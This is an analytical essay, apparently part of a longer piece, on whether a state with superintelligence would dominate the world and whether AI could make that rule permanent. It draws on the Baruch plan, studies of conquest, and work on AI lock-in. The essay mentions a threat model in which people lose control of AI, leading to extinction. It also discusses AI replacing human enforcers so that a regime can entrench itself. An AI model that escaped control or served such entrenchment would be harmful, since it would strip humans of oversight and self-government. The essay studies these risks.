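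Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of an AI 1,000 times more capable than they were in every field, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

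A pause by the United States alone would reduce the danger of American domination, but could give China time to catch up or take the lead. Appointing independent evaluators would be a more modest step. It would also be useful in an international agreement, because evaluators could learn what a laboratory was training without relying on satellites or spies. Beijing would probably want to choose some of them before trusting their reports.

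## Would a country able to dominate the world do so, and could its rule last?

Even if its rivals failed to stop it, a government might choose not to dominate the world. The United States didn't try to between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but this is the only precedent and a partial one, because it also had too few bombs to succeed. A government with superintelligence might be able to dominate other countries far more easily. It would have a reason to do so even if it wanted nothing they owned, because any of them might one day build a superintelligence too. How long its rule lasted would depend largely on whether AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose disobedience has ended many past regimes.

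### Forms of domination

| Form | What the leader does | Partial precedent | What the other country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexation | Takes the territory and governs it | Japan in Korea, 1910–45 | Nothing, as a state |
| Client states | Chooses or vetoes governments | The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1945–89 | Its flag and much of its daily administration |
| Forced disarmament and a ban on rival AI | Forbids certain weapons and research, and inspects | Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 | Whatever the ban doesn't cover |
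| Economic irrelevance | Outgrows the others and leaves them alone | None on this scale | Its independence, but little to bargain with |

A ban on rival AI may matter more than any other demand a dominant country could make, though it looks mild beside annexation. Amadori and colleagues point out that a country with a decisive advantage could stop every other AI programme by threat or force, which would make its position permanent. The other countries might keep their parliaments, laws and living standards, but they would lose their only realistic way of refusing later demands.

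Bans on rearmament used to fail because the victors lost interest in enforcing them. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 soldiers and prohibited an air force, yet by 1935 Hitler was rearming openly, and neither Britain nor France would go to war to stop him. A superintelligence that monitored every large data centre could enforce a ban without a war-weary public having to fight.

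A country that the leading power has merely outgrown isn't subjugated, since it can still refuse that power's demands. But its independence would then depend on the leading power not wanting anything it has.

### Where an unrestrained race leads

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens work out what governments would do if no international agreement prevented them from building dangerous AI. They assume that AI will do most of the research that improves AI, so the country with the best system will also improve it fastest. They also assume that this ability can be turned into overwhelming military power. The superpowers then race, and the race ends in one of three ways:

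- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.
- People lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or something nearly as bad.

The published summary gives no probabilities for these outcomes, which follow almost directly from the assumptions that a lead can only grow and that a large enough lead defeats every defence. If both are true, nobody can safely come second. So far, followers have stayed a few months behind, which doesn't establish that a lead can only grow.

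The three outcomes also leave out a winner that could dominate and decides to do less. The paper considers this mainly from the losers' side. It describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes for the best. Its patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the wager would pay off 24 per cent of the time. (A country with no better option might still take it.)

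If AI stops improving before it reaches that level, the four researchers make no detailed forecast. They warn that weaker AI could still produce weapons that upset nuclear deterrence, and that middle powers would lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. No country could veto penalties for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would dispose of its bombs.

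The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had the bombs and knew how to make them. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

Some people, including Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, preferred threats. In April 1948 Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and destroy its cities if it refused.

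President Harry Truman issued no such ultimatum. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin two months later, he supplied the city by air. He also sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but none of those sent to Britain had been modified to carry an atomic bomb.

An ultimatum would have been a poor gamble anyway. According to figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, the United States had only 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. It kept them unassembled, and putting one together took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western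 Europe.

But the United States was weak partly by choice, so weakness doesn't fully explain its restraint. A government bent on ruling the world would have built bombs faster, and would not have cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Truman also had moral objections. In July 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it killed women and children.

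The United States held back again in the mid-1950s, when it had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it. By then the Soviet Union could have destroyed cities in Western Europe, so this wasn't a free choice either.

I think the restraint was real, but it never had to withstand a temptation that was both cheap and likely to succeed.

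### Why the next leader might act

Bostrom discussed this episode in *Superintelligence* and gave several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They may doubt that their plan will work. They may already have most of what they want, so that ruling ten more countries isn't worth a small risk of disaster. Some will refuse to break moral rules or exceed the powers of their office. They also need an organisation to carry out their orders, and its members may disagree or disobey.

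A superintelligence would weaken several of these restraints. It could make success more certain, and it could do work that now needs thousands of cooperative people. It could also make domination less bloody. A president who would never kill 2.7 million people to stop a rival's weapons programme might agree to disable its data centres overnight without killing anyone. Bostrom therefore thought that a future power with a large enough advantage would be more likely to use it than the United States had been. (Whether it could safely disarm a nuclear power is a separate question.)

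Fear might lead even a contented government to seek control over other countries. Suppose its leader believed there was a 2 per cent chance each year that a hostile country would build a rival superintelligence. Over 30 years, the chance would be about 45 per cent. The obvious precaution would be to forbid other countries to build one, and to enforce the ban. The government could end up dominating the world this way while sincerely believing it was defending itself.

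Few governments openly want this much power. Katzke and Futerman say the main view in American politics is that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which they argue doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that great wealth might largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, but they also expect that the states most likely to develop the most powerful AI will be those seeking more influence abroad. If so, the winner will probably want more power than the average government does.

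### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied twentieth-century occupations, including those by Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union. He concluded that invaders can exploit an industrial society if they are ruthless enough to repress opposition and force people to cooperate. This challenged the view, which many scholars once held, that conquering a modern country was unprofitable because its people would strike, sabotage machinery and shoot at the occupiers. He roughly estimated that a conquered country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

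Liberman left out the costs of winning the war and of any response by other countries. That makes sense if the question is whether an occupation can be profitable in itself. It also fits this scenario, since a superintelligence might make both costs small.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted part of this but doubted the evidence. Countries that are easy to conquer are probably also easy to occupy, so a study of successful occupations will make occupation look easier than it is. France fell in weeks in 1940 and then produced a great deal for Germany. Britain, which Germany never invaded, might have been much harder to occupy.

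Brooks also thought that the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe lost money. He cited a RAND study that put the cost of the whole Soviet empire in 1980 at up to 3 per cent of national output, nearly two-thirds of it spent on Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the region came to $17 billion a year.

Brooks's main argument was that changes in production had made conquest less rewarding, though only in the most advanced countries. A modern product's parts come from many countries, so conquering one country secures only some of them. Firms also rely on alliances with foreign partners, who may withdraw after an invasion. Investors can easily move their money elsewhere. And in the richest economies, much of the wealth consists of what skilled people know, and an invader can't force them to have good ideas. Taiwan's chip factories illustrate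 all four problems, since they need foreign machines, foreign customers, constant investment and thousands of willing engineers. Brooks didn't think any one of these changes was decisive.

### What changes when machines do the work

AI could undo most of these changes. Resistance threatens a conqueror's profits mainly because the conqueror needs people to work. If robots and AI ran the factories, a strike would cost the conqueror little, and its own AI could supply the missing expertise.

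An invented example shows how much this could matter. A country has an output of 100, and its conqueror leaves the population the same amount to live on in both cases.

| | Economy that needs workers | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Output before conquest | 100 | 100 |
| Lost to strikes, sabotage and emigration | 35 | 5 |
| Left to the population | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of the occupation | 15 | 5 |
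| Profit for the conqueror | 10 | 50 |

If the conqueror could instead have gained 15 from ordinary trade with the country, invading the first economy would be a mistake, but invading the second would still be profitable.

But a leading country that can build machines quickly has little reason to steal them. If its stock of machines doubled every year, capturing factories equal to a third of its own would save it only about five months of building. Land, minerals and energy would be more tempting, because nobody can multiply them. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) reports that the states most interested in territory are those that get more of their income from land. An automated economy might start to resemble those states. The effect could be small at first, since land might provide only about 5 per cent of income in such an economy, but it would grow if a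 shortage of land or minerals began to limit production.

*Crude Calculations* (2021) examines how higher productivity affects what conquest costs the conqueror. Productivity raises the cost because every soldier could be producing more at home, but it also lowers the cost because better weapons let fewer soldiers do the job. The balance depends on what kind of innovation a country pays for.

Suppose a country could earn $40 billion a year from a neighbour's oilfields, but would need 200,000 soldiers to hold them. If each soldier could produce $150,000 a year in civilian work, the invasion costs $30 billion a year in lost output and is worthwhile. If civilian productivity doubles, the cost rises to $60 billion and the country is better off buying the oil. But if military inventions then cut the number of soldiers needed by nine-tenths, the cost falls to $6 billion.

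Since at least 1950, countries have put most of their investment in innovation into civilian uses, which helps explain why powerful countries seldom seize oilfields now. A government that commanded millions of automated researchers could easily change how much goes to civilian uses. So the long decline of conquest is evidence about how today's governments will behave, but weaker evidence about how one with superintelligence would.

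### The case for a benign leader

People who want democracies to win the AI race don't usually describe the result as domination. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries down. As more countries joined for a share of the benefits, the remaining adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same offer. Amodei compared this with "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. At best, he hoped, it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently holding the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

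Amodei later put more emphasis on limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. By September, when he called on companies to pace their work, he also wanted global cooperation, though he may still have supported the coalition.

Aschenbrenner proposed a more definite bargain with China and other adversaries. The United States would leave their internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would agree not to build their own. The United States would make the offer once it was clearly going to win. He expected the adversaries to agree because they would know they had lost, and he preferred a deal to a long standoff in which they might attack.

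There is a serious argument for each proposal. If somebody is going to have this much power, a government with elections, courts and a free press will probably use it better than one without them. A rule against new superintelligences might also protect everyone from reckless projects. But Amadori and colleagues note that people who hold these views regard China as a serious competitor and don't confidently predict that democracies will win. They recommend what democracies should try to do, but they don't show that it will turn out well.

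### Who would enforce the bargain?

Aschenbrenner's deal would give each side something, but only the United States could enforce it. The United States could destroy China's data centres if China secretly resumed work on superintelligence, while China could only protest if the United States began to interfere in its affairs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the same point about allies, who would have "absolutely no recourse" against a patron with superintelligence.

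American behaviour since 1945 supports both sides. The United States helped to rebuild Western Europe and Japan, and it gave its allies a real voice in institutions such as NATO. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that such institutions reassured weaker countries by restraining the strongest one. But the United States needed those allies against the Soviet Union, and they could have moved closer to Moscow. Where it needed a country less, it was often less considerate. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president. American democracy didn't protect Guatemalans, because they couldn't vote in American elections.

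A dominant country might keep its promises because doing so would cost it little. If it produced 100 times as much as the whole world does today, it could give away as much as the world now produces and still keep 99 per cent of its output. Other countries might then become richer than they have ever been.

But being rich would not stop them from being subjugated. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master can stop being kind at any time. A superpower could likewise stop being generous if it elected a new president or a small group seized its government. Forethought proposes to solve this problem by building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its owner disempower other countries, but the owner would have to agree to this before the other countries lost their leverage.

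### Why earlier empires ended

Political scientists have often expected other states to unite against any country that becomes too strong. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little, William Wohlforth and colleagues tested this idea on international systems from ancient Assyria to imperial China. They found that domination by one power was about as common as a balance among several. Threatened states often failed to cooperate, because each hoped others would do the fighting or tried to make its own peace with the conqueror.

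A state can conquer all its rivals and still fail to govern the territory it has won. In China, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals, one at a time, by 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed within about 15 years, mostly because of revolts.

Kaufman and colleagues thought that conquerors were often limited by how much territory they could administer, and that the spread of trade and warfare kept bringing empires into contact with new powers. A superintelligence could do the administration, and a state that already controlled the whole world would have no new powers to encounter.

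Most empires still fell eventually. Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. An old empire seemed no more or less likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. On that basis, the annual risk of collapse is just under 0.5 per cent, and an empire has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI cut the annual risk by 90 per cent, that chance would rise to about 63 per cent, and if it cut the risk by 99 per cent, to about 96 per cent.

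### Could AI remove the usual causes of collapse?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could remove nearly all of them, even without superintelligence. They call a feature of the world "locked in" when there was real uncertainty about it beforehand and very little afterwards.

| What has ended regimes | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
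| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the Soviet Union and China | AI doesn't age, and copies can replace one another |
| New technology and ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant government is too strong for any newcomer to overtake |
| Coups and revolts | East German forces let the protests of 1989 go ahead | Loyal AI replaces human soldiers and police |

The last row probably matters most. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people, plus a huge number of informers. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million officers. The Stasi's efforts were also useless once the Soviet Union would not send troops and the regime's own forces would not shoot. AI could let a state watch everyone with far fewer officers and use force without relying on people to obey orders to fire.

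Ageing may limit how long dictators rule less than it seems to. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else usually removes them first.

A lasting regime would also have to preserve its goals. Laws and scriptures are short, and later generations argue about what they mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing entire artificial minds that know the founders' wishes in detail. The regime's officials, also AIs, could start a fresh copy and ask it about any new problem. Ordinary error correction would keep the stored data intact, and storing copies in many places would protect against local disasters.

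The working systems might still change their goals as they learned. The government could reset them regularly, have others inspect them, or let several copies vote. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, and their errors were unrelated, a majority of nine would be wrong about once in 80 million decisions. But copies trained in the same way could easily share a flaw and all make the same mistake, so the paper suggests giving them different experiences before they vote. As a last resort, the government could ban any philosophy or technology that might change its values, but this would cause stagnation.

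Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defeating rivals solid, but are less sure that anyone can give AI the right goals and keep those goals from drifting. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted stagnation. They argue that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely, and the last step of their argument starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power.

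That starting point leaves out the rulers' politics. Some empires ended partly because governments at home gave them up. Britain's Labour government decided to leave India in 1947, though the Second World War had exhausted Britain and ruling India was becoming impossible. Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send the army into Eastern Europe in 1989. A superintelligence would have made both empires easier to hold, but their leaders might still not have wanted to. As long as voters or new leaders can change what the AI does, foreign rule can end in the same way. Amadori and colleagues also question whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own country stable.

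A government that wanted permanent rule would have to take this power of revision away from its successors, and eventually from itself. Few leaders would agree to that all at once, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime could first make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, as it gained experience with AI and became surer of what it wanted. An emergency ban on rival AI could be the first step.
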